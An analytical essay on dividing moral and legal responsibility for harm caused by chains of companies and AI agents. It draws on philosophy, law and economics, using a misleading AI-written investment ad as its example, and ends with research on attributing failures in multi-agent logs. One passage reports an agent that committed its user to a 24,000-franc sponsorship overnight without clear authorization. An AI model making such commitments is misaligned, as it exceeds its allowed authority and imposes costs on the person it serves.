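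Pettit did suggest a reason to hold a loosely organized group responsible anyway, since doing so may push its members to organize. If the public blamed the advertising industry as a whole, the industry might set up a body that could check ads across companies. Blame could be useful pressure, but it would do little for the investor, who has nobody to send the demand to until such a body exists.

Blaming a group can also let its members escape blame, which is one reason to share Thompson's distrust of collective responsibility. List and Pettit replied that a group's responsibility is in addition to that of the people who acted for it. Managers who knowingly approved a misleading campaign would still be to blame for approving it.

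### Voids and fragments

In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees examine more precisely when an outcome can occur without anyone being responsible for it. They hold a person responsible for a feature of an outcome if the person can act intentionally, contributed causally to that feature, and could have acted in a way less likely to contribute to it. For causation, they use the NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Something can therefore be a cause even if the outcome would have happened without it.

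On this account, the three managers are responsible after all. Manager A could have voted that the fund was unlawful, which would have created a majority against it and stopped the ad. Pettit's conclusion holds only if it is unacceptable for A to vote against A's own belief to stop the ad, and Braham and van Hees consider such a vote a reasonable option.

Braham and van Hees accept that in some cases no one is responsible for an outcome, which they call a responsibility void. For example, two friends agree to meet but forget to settle whether at Grand Central Station or Café Central. Each picks one at random, and they miss each other. Neither is responsible for the failure, since neither had a choice that would have made it less likely.

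Responsibility voids differ from fragmentation, where different people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. Suppose a hiring committee gives a job to Ben, a theorist. A member who voted for Alice, another theorist, may be partly responsible for the committee hiring a theorist, but not for it hiring a man.

Their main result is a theorem that covers any decision procedure, including chains of separate decisions. If a procedure never produces a void and never fragments responsibility, it has a dictator, a participant who can force any outcome. So when several parties have real influence, at least one possible combination of their choices will lead to a void or to fragmentation. The theorem does not show how often this happens, and it treats every feature of an outcome, however trivial, as potentially relevant.

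The theorem suggests that responsibility is normally fragmented among the companies in an advertising chain. The advertiser is responsible for the misleading wording, and the platform for the ad reaching a vulnerable audience. Braham and van Hees prefer fragmentation to voids, since a void would let culpable managers escape responsibility. But they recognize that fragmentation has a drawback, because anyone who wants compensation must argue about which features matter most, and every party will have an interest in disputing the answer.

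A true responsibility void seems less likely among companies than between the two friends. Suppose the model provider labels AI-written ads in one technical format while the platform checks for another, so the platform never detects the labels. If neither company could have known what the other would choose, they are in the same position as the friends. But the companies could have agreed on a format beforehand, and they can be held responsible for not doing so.

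A void could also arise from reasonable mistakes. The advertiser and the platform might each believe, with good reason, that the other checks financial claims. Braham and van Hees think such cases are rare in committees, but admit that their argument is not very convincing outside them. Such a mistake could easily happen once in an advertising chain, where each company sees so little of the others, but it is harder to excuse after the first complaints arrive.

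### Duties to change the system

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young doubted that blame was the best place to start. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) used the example of clothes made in sweatshops. The US retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an American importer, which passed the specifications to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, who used smaller factories, which sent some of the work to people's homes. The factory owners could plausibly say that competition left them little choice about wages. The retailers had more power but often no legal responsibility for the factories.

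Under what Young calls the liability model, people find and blame the party whose voluntary act caused the harm, usually for something that is over. Her social connection model covers harms that ordinary, accepted behavior keeps producing. Everyone who contributes to the process shares a duty to help change it, even if nobody can trace a specific injury to any one contributor. The duty mainly concerns the future, and people can carry it out only by acting together.

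Young later gave four grounds for working out what each participant should do: power, privilege, interest and collective ability (listed in Gunnemyr 2020, *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*). In advertising, power belongs mainly to the platform, which sets the ranking rules, and privilege to the companies that profit most from the present arrangement. Those with an interest in change include honest funds that lose auctions to misleading ads, and the investors themselves. Young included victims because they often know the most about the problem, but she stressed that they may need other people's support. Collective ability belongs to groups that can already act together, such as trade associations and large advertisers.

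A structural injustice, in Young's sense, requires a systematic threat to a large group of people, so one misleading campaign would not qualify. The for-profit college ads are a better example. If ad delivery regularly steers ads for such colleges toward Black students, there is an ongoing process to be changed, even if no one can identify the students who enrolled because of it.

Gunnemyr objects that taking part in a process is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a duty to change it. People who have nothing to do with child prostitution, but could greatly reduce it, surely have some responsibility to act. Others take part in a harmful process but have an excuse, or more pressing obligations. He suspects that participation seems important because participants usually have some other connection to the injustice: they cause it, are to blame for it, benefit from it, have ties to the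 victims or can help. This seems right, and it makes the model more useful for advertising. A security company that could detect misleading ads might have a duty to share what it knows, even if it has never sold an ad.

Martha Nussbaum raises a more serious objection in her foreword to Young's posthumous book, *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). If people have duties toward the future but are never blamed for the past, they can neglect those duties year after year and start each one with a clean record. Young's defenders can point out that she kept the liability model for identifiable wrongs. Knowingly ignoring a duty to fix something could itself be such a wrong. A platform that learns that its ranking favors misleading ads and does nothing for three years would then be to blame for its inaction, even if not for the original design.

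### Responsibility without fault

Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, goes further and separates responsibility from intention altogether. He begins with a point of logic. If Alice means to cause *a*, Bob means to cause *b*, and *a* and *b* together cause *C*, it does not follow that Alice and Bob mean to cause *C*. An ethics that examines only intentions will therefore miss harms that arise from a combination of innocent acts. Floridi proposes to start from the harm and work backward:

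1. Identify the harmful outcome.
2. Identify the network of agents that caused it.
3. Treat every agent in the network as equally and fully responsible, unless it can show a reason to reduce or remove its share.
4. Correct the outcome, and repeat until the result is acceptable.

Floridi borrows the idea from backpropagation, the method for training neural networks that passes an error backward through the network. The analogy is imperfect because backpropagation corrects each connection according to how much it affected the error, whereas he starts by giving every agent maximum responsibility.

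Two Dutch court cases show how his exceptions could work. Traffic rules allowed only two cyclists to ride side by side. In a 1948 case where a third had joined them, the Supreme Court held all three fully responsible, because any of them could easily have ended the violation. In a 1931 case, a fourth boat had moored beside three others where the rules allowed only three. The court held only the fourth responsible, because the others would have found it much harder to move. In the investment example, the advertiser and the platform resemble the cyclists, while a news site that receives its ads automatically is more like one of the first three boats.

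One objection is that it is unfair to hold people responsible for a harm they neither intended nor could have prevented. Floridi concedes that this is sometimes true and calls such cases tragic. In other cases, he argues, the unfairness is at least partly offset if everyone knows the rule in advance. Two cyclists who know that all three riders will be fined if a third joins them have a reason to keep the third from joining. The rule is meant to prevent harm more than to punish.

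This reply works better for cyclists than for companies in an advertising chain. A cyclist can see the third rider arrive, but a model provider may never learn which platform or exchange its customer used. Announcing the rule does not give the provider that information. Floridi allows responsibility to vary with an agent's ability to avoid the harm, which would deal with much of the unfairness. But someone then has to assess each company's ability, and he recognizes that this takes judgment. He also worries that the rule could make people too cautious and discourage innovation.

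### Overlapping duties

In *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, the Leiden University legal scholars Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025) combine several of these ideas into a proposal for reforming the law. They argue that the supposed gap in responsibility between companies is often an overlap. Developers keep changing AI systems after release, often using data from the people who use them, so design, deployment and use overlap, though discussions of liability tend to treat them as separate stages. The investment ad is an example if the advertiser feeds the platform's results back to the model.

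Custers and colleagues define a liability gap as any case where legal liability does not match moral responsibility. A victim going without compensation is not enough to create a gap, because sometimes nobody ought to pay, as is usually true when lightning strikes someone. A gap can arise because no one is liable, because the wrong party is liable (often the person who happened to be operating the machine), because several parties blame one another, or because each party relies on whichever legal system suits it best. Of these causes, the most likely in the investment ad case is that the companies blame one another.

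Custers and colleagues would hold a party responsible if it was at fault, could have prevented the harm, or benefited from the activity. An advertiser that never read its own ads would be at fault. The platform could have prevented much of the harm by changing how it selected ads, and the exchange benefited from each sale. Custers and colleagues also separate the duty to report a risk from the duty to fix it. An exchange that notices a burst of complaints may be unable to judge the fund, but it can report them to the platform and the advertiser.

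They would have the law presume every party liable unless it could prove that it had no control at all. Each liable party would then pay in proportion to its control or influence. They would also add fiduciary duties, the strict duties of loyalty and care that a lawyer owes a client. It is hard to see how these would work in advertising, because a fiduciary is supposed to avoid conflicts of interest and a platform earns its money by selling advertisers access to its users.

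Critics could say that the proposal only shifts the problem, because the parties would still argue about their shares. Custers and colleagues accept that finding the right shares will remain complicated, but they reply that the victim's position would still improve. At present, a victim may approach each company separately and be turned away by all of them. Under a presumption of liability, the companies would have to explain what they controlled, which would help an investor who cannot see inside any of the four systems. Custers and colleagues acknowledge that the presumption could also lead companies to avoid learning about risks so that they could later deny having had any control.

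### Why the shares remain open

A company is not excused under any of these theories merely because its contribution was small or because it did not intend the harm. Kutz requires an intention to take part, but not an intention to cause harm. A company has a much stronger excuse if it had good reasons for not knowing about the harm or had no real alternative.

A person who is not to blame for a harm may still have to answer for it. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, discusses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. Kiener argues that anyone who causes a type of harm they had a duty to guard against must answer for it, which can mean explaining what happened, showing that they took care, or apologizing. He extends this to people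 who made only a small contribution to an accident involving AI, and concludes that such accidents have an abundance of responsible people. Some philosophers disagree. David Shoemaker, for example, holds that the driver is not answerable, because the accident does not reflect his judgment.

Being answerable for harm also does not mean owing money for it. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) warn that people often conclude that a party is to blame because it was a cause, and that whoever was closest to the accident can become a scapegoat. Causing or contributing to the harm is normally necessary for moral or legal responsibility, but other conditions must also be met.

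Moral theory is least helpful in deciding how much responsibility each party bears. Kiener discusses two versions of a shooting by two assassins. In one, either bullet alone would have killed the victim. In the other, both were needed. If causing something means supplying the energy that produces it, each assassin contributed less in the version where both bullets were needed. If it means making a difference to whether it happens, each contributed more in that version, because the victim would have lived if either had not fired. Philosophers defend both accounts of causation, so even people who agree that responsibility should be proportional to causal contribution can disagree about how much each party bears.

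The investment ad raises the same difficulty. Suppose investors lost $1 million, and would have lost almost nothing if either the advertiser had removed the misleading versions or the platform had not favored them. Each company made a difference of nearly $1 million, so the two differences add up to almost twice the actual loss. Both companies bear some responsibility, but these theories don't determine whether each should pay half or one should pay nine-tenths.

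## Which allocation gives each party a reason to take care

Economists ask which division of the loss would have led the companies to prevent it, so far as prevention was worth its cost, whereas moral philosophers ask how much each company deserves to bear. On the economists' view, the best outcome has the lowest total of harm and spending on prevention. It usually leaves some harm, because past a certain point another dollar spent on checking prevents less than a dollar of loss.

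### Three companies and three checks

An invented example helps compare the possible rules. The advertiser, a small firm, had closed by the time investors complained, which leaves the model provider, the platform and the ad exchange. Each of the three can check a campaign of investment ads for misleading claims. The check costs the provider $12,000, the platform $15,000 and the exchange $20,000. The expected harm, meaning the average loss over many such campaigns, is $120,000 if nobody checks, $72,000 with any one check, $42,000 with any two and $27,000 with all three. Each extra check prevents less harm because the others have already caught the most obvious claims.

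| Who checks | Cost of checks | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Provider | 12 | 72 | 84 |
| Platform | 15 | 72 | 87 |
| Exchange | 20 | 72 | 92 |
| Provider and platform | 27 | 42 | 69 |
| Provider and exchange | 32 | 42 | 74 |
| Platform and exchange | 35 | 42 | 77 |
| All three | 47 | 27 | 74 |

The best outcome is for only the provider and the platform to check, because adding the exchange's check would cost 20 and prevent just 15 of harm.

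If no company has to pay for the investors' losses, none has a financial reason to check apart from its reputation, and the total is 120. The British economist Arthur Pigou analyzed this kind of problem in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), with examples that included a railway whose engines threw sparks that damaged the woods beside the line. If the railway does not pay for the trees, it will run its trains as though the damage cost nothing. The remedy, now called a Pigouvian tax, is a tax equal to the harm, which gives the company the same reason to prevent the damage as everyone else has.

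A tax like this works best when there is one railway. Cooter and Porat (2005), in *Total Liability for Excessive Harm*, point out that the authorities can set it only if they can prove how much harm each company caused. In the three-check example, the authorities would know that a campaign cost investors 72 but not how much of that to charge each company.

Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that a tax might be unnecessary if people could bargain without cost. His best-known example is a rancher whose cattle trample a neighboring farmer's crops. If a fence costs less than the crops it would save, someone will pay for it, and the law only determines who. A rancher who is liable for the crops will build the fence to avoid paying damages, and if the rancher is not liable, the farmer will pay for it.

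By the same reasoning, the investors could offer the provider 13 and the platform 16 to run their checks. Both companies would make a small profit, and the investors would pay 29 to cut their expected losses by 78. But the investors cannot make this bargain, because nobody knows who they will be before the ad runs. There may be thousands of them, each better off if the others pay, and they can't tell whether a company ran its check. Anyone suspicious enough to pay for a check could instead not invest. Coase did not think bargaining was usually free, and where it is too costly, the choice of who is liable affects how much harm occurs.

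In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the loss should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, often called the least-cost avoider. In the example, this is the provider. If it alone had to pay for the harm, it would spend 12 on its check to reduce its bill by 48, and the total would be 84.

That is much better than 120, but the platform would not run its check, even though the check costs 15 and would prevent another 30 of harm. As Cooter and Porat note, Calabresi did not discuss making more than one party liable for the same accident. It can also be hard to identify the least-cost avoider. A model provider can scan text cheaply, but its check might miss a lot because the provider cannot see the fund's accounts.

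### Dividing the loss

Suppose instead that all three companies are strictly liable and each pays a third of the harm. When nobody else is checking, a company that runs its check reduces the harm by 48 and its own bill by 16. That saving exceeds the cost of the check for the provider and the platform, but not for the exchange. Once one company checks, a second check would reduce the harm by 30 and the second checker's bill by only 10, which is less than any of the checks cost. So only one company checks, and the total is 84 or 87, depending on which one.

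Each company pays the full cost of its own check but receives only a third of the benefit. The problem grows with the number of companies. In an example from Cooter and Porat, identical factories can each spend 25 to prevent pollution that does 50 of harm. If two factories split the bill for the harm equally, each only breaks even by cleaning up. With three or more, cleaning up costs a factory more than it saves, so none will do it.

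Unequal shares can work better. If the platform checks, the provider's check is worth its cost of 12 only if the provider pays at least 40% of the harm, because the check prevents 30 of harm. The platform must pay at least half. If the provider pays 45%, the platform 55% and the exchange nothing, the provider and the platform both check, the total is 69, and the investors recover everything they lose. But this depends on the particular numbers. If the platform's check cost 19, it would still be best for both companies to check, but the platform would have to pay more than 63% of the harm and the provider at least 40%. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so no division of the harm would give both companies enough reason to check.

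Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) why this difficulty is so common. "Moral hazard" means the temptation to take less care when others bear part of the loss. Border's lecture notes on the paper, *Moral hazard in teams* (2004), describe the problem as how to pay team members who can observe what the team produces but not how hard each person works. Holmström proved that if the members divide exactly what the team produces, and each can work a little more or a little less, no division gives all of them a reason to make the best effort.

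The same argument applies to dividing a loss. Let *s* be the share of the harm that a company pays. The company will keep spending on care until its last dollar prevents 1/*s* dollars of harm. The public is best served if the company stops when its last dollar prevents one dollar of harm, so *s* must equal 1. For three companies, the shares would then have to add up to 3, but they add up to only 1 if the companies together pay exactly what the victims lost. The 45/55 split avoided this problem only because the companies had to run the whole check or none of it, and the platform would have checked slightly less thoroughly if it could.

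Bargaining among the companies could also help. Suppose they share the harm equally and only the provider checks. If the platform checked too, each company's bill would fall by 10. The provider and the exchange could each pay the platform 3, reducing the cost of its check from 15 to 9, and all three would be better off. Cooter and Porat accept that perfect cooperation of this kind would fix the weakness of equal shares. But the provider and the exchange may never have heard of each other, and they would need a way to confirm that the platform had checked.

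### Judging each company's conduct

Holmström's result concerns payments that depend only on the total. A court in a negligence case also looks at what each company did. Suppose it decides that reasonable care requires the provider and the platform to run their checks, but doesn't require the exchange to run one. If the provider skips its check, it owes damages of at least 30 for the extra harm, so it spends the 12. The platform spends 15 for the same reason. The total is 69, and neither company owes damages because both took reasonable care.

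The investors are left with 42. The court also has to know which checks are worth requiring. If it put the duty only on the exchange, perhaps because the exchange handled the ad last, the exchange would check and the total would be 92. If it put the duty on all three, the total would be 74.

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared negligence with strict liability in a 1980 article and again in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*. Suppose a company spends *x* on care, and an accident then has probability *p*(*x*) and would do harm *h*. The best level of care minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. A strictly liable company pays both parts of this sum, so it chooses that level. A company facing a negligence rule also chooses it if the court sets the standard there, because taking less care would add more in expected damages than it saves.

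The two rules differ in how much of the activity they encourage. In another of Cooter and Porat's examples, a factory's smoke does 150 of harm. The factory can prevent 30 of this by spending 15 on precautions, and another 20 by cutting production, which loses it 10 in profit. Under strict liability it does both, and the harm falls to 100. Under negligence it takes the precautions but doesn't cut production, because the court examines only the precautions, and the harm falls to 120.

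Under negligence, a platform that ran the required check on every campaign would have no reason to carry fewer ads for risky funds, even though each campaign would still cost investors 42 on average. Strict liability would give it a reason to charge those funds more or turn some of them away. Under strict liability, a court also would not need to find out what a check costs or how well it works.

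A negligence rule has an advantage if the victims can also take care. Investors who bear the remaining losses have more reason to read the fund's documents than investors who expect a full refund. Cooter and Porat note that a company could instead pay damages to the state, which would give both sides a reason to take care but leave the victims uncompensated.

Shavell's favorable result for strict liability also assumes that the company pays for all the harm its carelessness causes. When several companies split the damages, strict liability can lead to too little care, as it did when each paid a third.

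### Making each company pay for everyone

If a court cannot see who checked, it could make every company pay for the entire harm. When the provider and the platform both check, each of the three companies would then owe 42. The provider would not drop its check, because it would save 12 and owe another 30. The platform would save 15 and also owe another 30. The exchange would not add a check, since it would spend 20 to save 15. The total is therefore 69 again. (There is one tie. If the provider and the exchange were already checking, the platform would spend 15 to save exactly 15, so the companies could stay at 74.)

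But the companies now pay 126 for harm of 42. Even if the investors are compensated in full, 84 is left over for the state or someone else. Holmström showed that this kind of imbalance is necessary. It works less well if the people who pay dislike risk, as Rasmusen (1987) points out in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*. Rasmusen also examined a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member of the team when the result is poor. This contract keeps the payments in balance and can still produce the best effort in some cases, but a court seems unlikely to spare one company and punish the other two for the same loss.

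Cooter and Porat identify two problems with charging every company for the entire harm. First, the companies may collude to take too much care. A third check that costs 20 and prevents only 15 of harm would reduce their combined damages by 45, so together they would pay for it. Second, companies may leave the business, which Cooter and Porat consider the decisive problem. An exchange that earned 30 from a campaign and owed 42 in damages would stop carrying such ads, even if its service was worth far more than any harm it added. They see a partial parallel in the US Superfund law on hazardous waste, which can make the owner of contaminated land pay for the cleanup even if the owner had nothing to do with the dumping.

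Their own proposal, total liability for excessive harm, would make each company pay only the amount by which everyone's combined harm exceeds the best achievable level. In the three-check example, this level is 42. If only one company checked, the harm would be 72 and each of the three would owe 30. Another company would then find it worthwhile to check, the harm would fall to 42, and nobody would owe anything.

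One of Cooter and Porat's hypothetical cases resembles an AI supply chain. One company makes bottles and another fills them with soda. Some bottles explode, and nobody can tell whether the glass or the filling was at fault. An agency could work out how many injuries would occur if both companies followed best practices, and fine both if the actual number was higher. A Florida policy used a similar group target. Farmers whose land drained into the Everglades faced a rising tax per acre unless the area as a whole cut its phosphorus runoff by more than 25%.

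In 1988 the economist Kathleen Segerson proposed a related charge for pollution that nobody can trace to a particular source, such as farm runoff. Each polluter would pay for all of the group's pollution above a target, and would receive a subsidy if the total fell below it. Cooter and Porat object to the subsidy. In the three-check example, a third check would bring the harm 15 below the target and earn each company 15. No company would pay 20 for that check on its own, but together they would receive 45, so they would have a reason to collude and check too much.

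Without the subsidy, collusion does less damage, and in this example it would even help. Any two checks meet the target of 42, so companies acting separately could end up with the platform's and the exchange's checks, at a total cost of 77. If they negotiated, they would choose the cheapest pair. Cooter and Porat rule out the costlier outcome in their proofs by assuming that harm and costs change smoothly and that there is only one best point.

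Their rule also leaves 42 of harm with the investors, so it attracts somewhat too many companies into the business. Cooter and Porat would correct this with a tax on taking part.

They recommend the rule only where the authorities can measure the total harm, can calculate the best achievable level, and face fairly few companies. Advertising chains often don't meet these conditions. Most scam victims never complain to the government, according to the FTC, and people can lose money in a risky fund even if its ads were honest. The authorities could search for the right target by lowering it slightly each year until companies preferred to pay. If they stopped too early, companies would take too little care. If they set the target too low, even careful companies would owe money and might collude to take more care than was worthwhile.

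### Companies that cannot pay

All these rules work less well when a company cannot pay what it owes. Suppose an expected harm of 120 is a 10% chance of losing 1,200, and each company is liable for the entire loss, but the provider has only 250. If nobody else is checking, the provider's check lowers the chance of an accident by 4 percentage points, to 6%. This is worth 48 to a company that can pay the whole 1,200, but only 10 to the provider, which has no more than 250 to lose, so the provider will not spend 12 on the check.

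The platform and the exchange would then check, at a total cost of 77, although the provider could have done the exchange's work for 8 less. Cooter and Porat describe this indirect effect, in which one company's likely bankruptcy raises the potential bills of the others. Joint and several liability creates a similar burden by letting victims collect the whole loss from any company that can pay.

Negligence is somewhat more robust in this case. If a careless company owes the whole loss and the platform is already checking, a provider that skips its check has a 6% chance of losing its 250 in assets, an average loss of 15. The check costs 12, so the provider does it. With less than 200 in assets, it would skip the check. The advertiser is often the hardest party to deter, since a firm that plans to close before investors complain has almost nothing to lose.

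Limited funds can also prevent private bargaining from solving the problem. *Decentralization and Collusion* (Baliga and Sjöström, 1998) studies agents who work on a project one after another, know things their employer does not, and can make deals among themselves. Because there was a limit on how much the agents could be made to pay, Coase's argument did not apply, and how the employer divided the rewards affected the result.

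### When a weak safety rule backfires

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models an AI supply chain in which a model provider invests in safety and a deployer then improves the product further. Safer products bring in more revenue, which the companies split in proportions they agree on before either invests. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so doubling that safety quadruples the cost. A regulator can require a minimum level of safety from either company or both.

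The simplest version sets the cost and revenue figures to 1. If the companies divide the revenue equally, the provider raises safety from 0 to 0.25 and the deployer raises it to 0.5. Now suppose the regulator requires the deployer's product to reach 0.49, slightly less than it already does. The provider can stop investing, because the deployer must then reach 0.49 on its own or leave the market, and it can just afford to comply. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49, the provider's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.245, and the deployer's profit falls from about 0.19 to 0.005.

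In this version, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and a minimum just above 0.375 reduces it by about a quarter. A lower minimum has no effect, because the provider earns more by investing as much as before. Laufer and colleagues proved that whenever both companies get some of the revenue, some weak rule of this kind will reduce safety. The effect is larger when the provider's share is larger.

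Requirements on both companies can instead raise both safety and profits. If the provider must reach 0.5 and the deployer 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. Mutual promises to invest more would not reliably achieve this, because once the provider had reached 0.5, the deployer would earn more by stopping at 0.75. This is Holmström's team problem again, since each company pays the full cost of its own investment but receives only half of the revenue that investment brings in. The two requirements solve the problem by holding both companies to the higher levels.

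*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reached a different conclusion about weak rules. In its model, one provider supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use the provider's AI in their customer service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency is fined or its reputation suffers. The provider invests in safety before negotiating a fee with each firm. The firms then decide how much more safety to add and compete for customers.

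The provider may still invest too little in safety. Its work makes every firm's product safer, but it receives only part of the benefit through its fees. Together, the firms would be willing to pay more for a safer model, but they don't because each negotiates separately. The provider invests more if it charges a subscription than if it charges by the amount of text processed. The firms tend to invest more than would maximize the industry's combined profit, because each hopes to take customers from its rivals.

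In this model, a low minimum safety level changes nothing and a higher one increases safety, whether it applies to the provider or to the firms. But a very strict minimum could cause firms to stop using AI or drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the quadratic costs used by Laufer and colleagues and to their simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The costs affect how the deployer responds to a less safe model. In the version by Laufer and colleagues, an unregulated deployer adds the same amount of safety to any model it receives, so a less safe model leads to a less safe product. A legal minimum forces the deployer to make up the difference, which lets the provider cut back on safety without losing much revenue. In Tsoy's version, each extra unit of safety investment costs a firm the same amount. A firm that receives a less safe model therefore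 makes up the difference even without a legal minimum, and a minimum below the level it would choose has no effect.

The provider's incentive to invest in safety also depends on when it bargains. If its share is already fixed, it can cut back on safety without losing any of that share. If it bargains after investing, a less safe model earns a lower fee because it is worth less to the firms. Tsoy changed several assumptions at once, so the comparison doesn't show which matters most. But it suggests that a weak rule for deployers is riskier when the provider has fixed its terms in advance and deployers find it increasingly expensive to correct a poor model.

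Both models assume that companies lose money when their products are unsafe. But the misleading investment ad brings in more sign-ups than the careful one, and everyone who sells the advertising can profit from it. Unless someone makes these companies pay for the losses, they are closer to the three companies with no liability than to Tsoy's travel agencies.

Tsoy also considered what would happen if a regulator moved part of the firms' existing liability to the provider. If the provider and each firm bargain over both the fee and the firm's safety spending, the provider charges more, and safety and profits stay the same, much as Coase would have predicted. Adding new liability can increase safety, but it also reduces the profits that pay for safety investment. The finding that moving existing liability changes neither safety nor profits depends on the companies having a contract that lets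 them adjust the price. The model provider has one with the advertiser but may have none with the platform or the exchange, so moving liability among those companies could change how much care each takes.

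## Proving cause and dividing the damages

A liability rule gives companies a reason to take care only if victims can win claims under it. An investor who sues over the misleading ad can fail at any of four steps: finding out which system did what, proving that a company's conduct caused the loss, getting the court to decide how much each company owes, and collecting the money.

### Finding out which system did what

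The investor may start with little more than the memory of an ad. The useful evidence is in records that four companies keep separately. Proving cause requires linking a sentence in the provider's records to a particular ad on the platform, and then linking that ad to the site that showed it to the investor.

Proving cause and dividing damages is even harder when AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, choose one another. Srinivasan, a law student writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, describes a situation where one company's agent hands part of a task to a second company's agent, which calls on a third. No person chose that combination, and the company that started the task may not know which agents took part. Companies often keep no record of what passed between the agents, so a court has no basis for dividing fault. Srinivasan would require a log entry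 at every handoff, recording which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it.

The last item requires a reliable way to identify agents, because a record of what an agent did is of little use to someone who cannot find out whose agent it was. The US standards agency NIST made agent identity a priority of an initiative it announced in February 2026, but Srinivasan notes that no law yet requires companies to use such standards.

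Logs can also be incomplete or misleading. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, point out that the reasoning behind a decision may be spread across several agents, so no single log contains all of it. Companies may also use the same label to mean different things. For example, an advertiser might mark an ad "approved" because a manager liked it, and the platform might assume a lawyer had checked the claims. Reid and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct a sample of completed tasks from the records and measuring how often they get it right. A company that did this regularly would learn whether its logs were good enough before it needed them in court.

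Sometimes a log is nearly enough to establish what went wrong. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes using the record of exchanges between a user and an agent as the main evidence of where a task failed. In one real case, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. A complete log would show whether he had ever authorized such a payment. Yao also notes that California's AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a standalone defense. But using logs as the main evidence works best with one user and one agent. The advertising chain has several logs, and the companies that hold them may be defendants.

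*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes arranging the evidence in a graph that links people, companies and AI systems by cause and effect. For each system, a court would look at the goals it pursued, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, and treat these as evidence of whether the people behind it were at fault. A platform's internal fraud score would matter a lot, because it shows what the platform could foresee. The graph could make a complicated case easier to follow, but the court would still have to judge how much weight to give each link.

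### Locating the faulty agent automatically

Reading long logs is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 systems of cooperating AI agents. Three experts identified the agent responsible in each log and the step where it made the decisive error. This took them about 84 hours in total, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their answers.

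The researchers then gave the logs to language models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4o. The models found the right agent at most 53.5% of the time, when they were shown the whole log at once, and the right step at most 14.2% of the time, when they went through the log one step at a time. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, every method almost always missed the right step.

Later systems do much better on this benchmark, called Who&When. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models, including Anthropic's Opus 5, by directly asking them to attribute failures. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that first maps which steps used information from which earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects.

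| Study | Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best methods | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Opus 5 | Who&When, short logs | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Opus 5 | Who&When, long logs | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Deng and colleagues, best model | Who&When, all logs | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues, best model | Who&When Pro, text only | 85.4% | 80.3% |

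The rows are not strictly comparable. The percentages for Opus 5 on long logs imply a test set of only 28, for example.

In one of the failures, a group of agents had to count how many films appeared on two box-office lists. One agent retrieved a list correctly at step 12, another misread it at step 16 and left out *Demon Slayer*, and at step 19 the group answered five instead of six. Someone who looked only at the answer might blame the last agent or the website. By connecting the three steps, Deng and colleagues' system traced the error to the misreading at step 16.

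The high scores on Who&When Pro partly reflect how its creators made it. According to *ReCast* (2026), they took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept only those that then failed. This produced 12,326 failures with reliable labels, but it also guarantees that every failure, unlike emergent harm, has one identifiable mistake behind it.

The older benchmark has a similar limitation. Zhang and colleagues count an error as decisive if correcting it and continuing correctly from there would have led to success, and they choose the earliest error that qualifies. In the investment example, this rule would pick out the misleading text and ignore the platform and the exchange. *DCFA* (2026) covers failures that no single correction would fully repair, but it still names only the error whose correction would help most.

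Identifying a single agent makes sense for an engineer who wants to know what to fix first. But a court has to consider everyone whose carelessness contributed to the harm, so a method that identifies only one agent could score 100% on the benchmark and still miss most of the defendants. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) comes closer to what a court needs. It argues that a failure can have several valid explanations that point to different agents, and that a good method should find all the reasonable ones.

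Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a "Downstream Principle": whoever receives an output is responsible for accepting it, because they could have refused. The advertiser accepted the model's text, the platform accepted the ad, and the exchange accepted it from the platform. But the investor also accepted the offer, and Burgess gives the end user final responsibility for using the service at all. This seems wrong when the ad gave the investor no way to tell that its claims were misleading. Burgess allows that negligence elsewhere can change how blame is divided, and that complicated cases will probably end in a compromise.

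### Proving that it made a difference

The usual legal test of causation is whether the loss would have happened but for what each company's system did. If the investor would still have put money into the fund after reading a careful ad, the misleading wording did not cause the loss.

The but-for test fails when each of several causes was enough to produce the harm by itself. If an investor saw an ad on two news sites and either showing alone would have persuaded them, neither showing is a but-for cause, even though the ads did persuade the investor.

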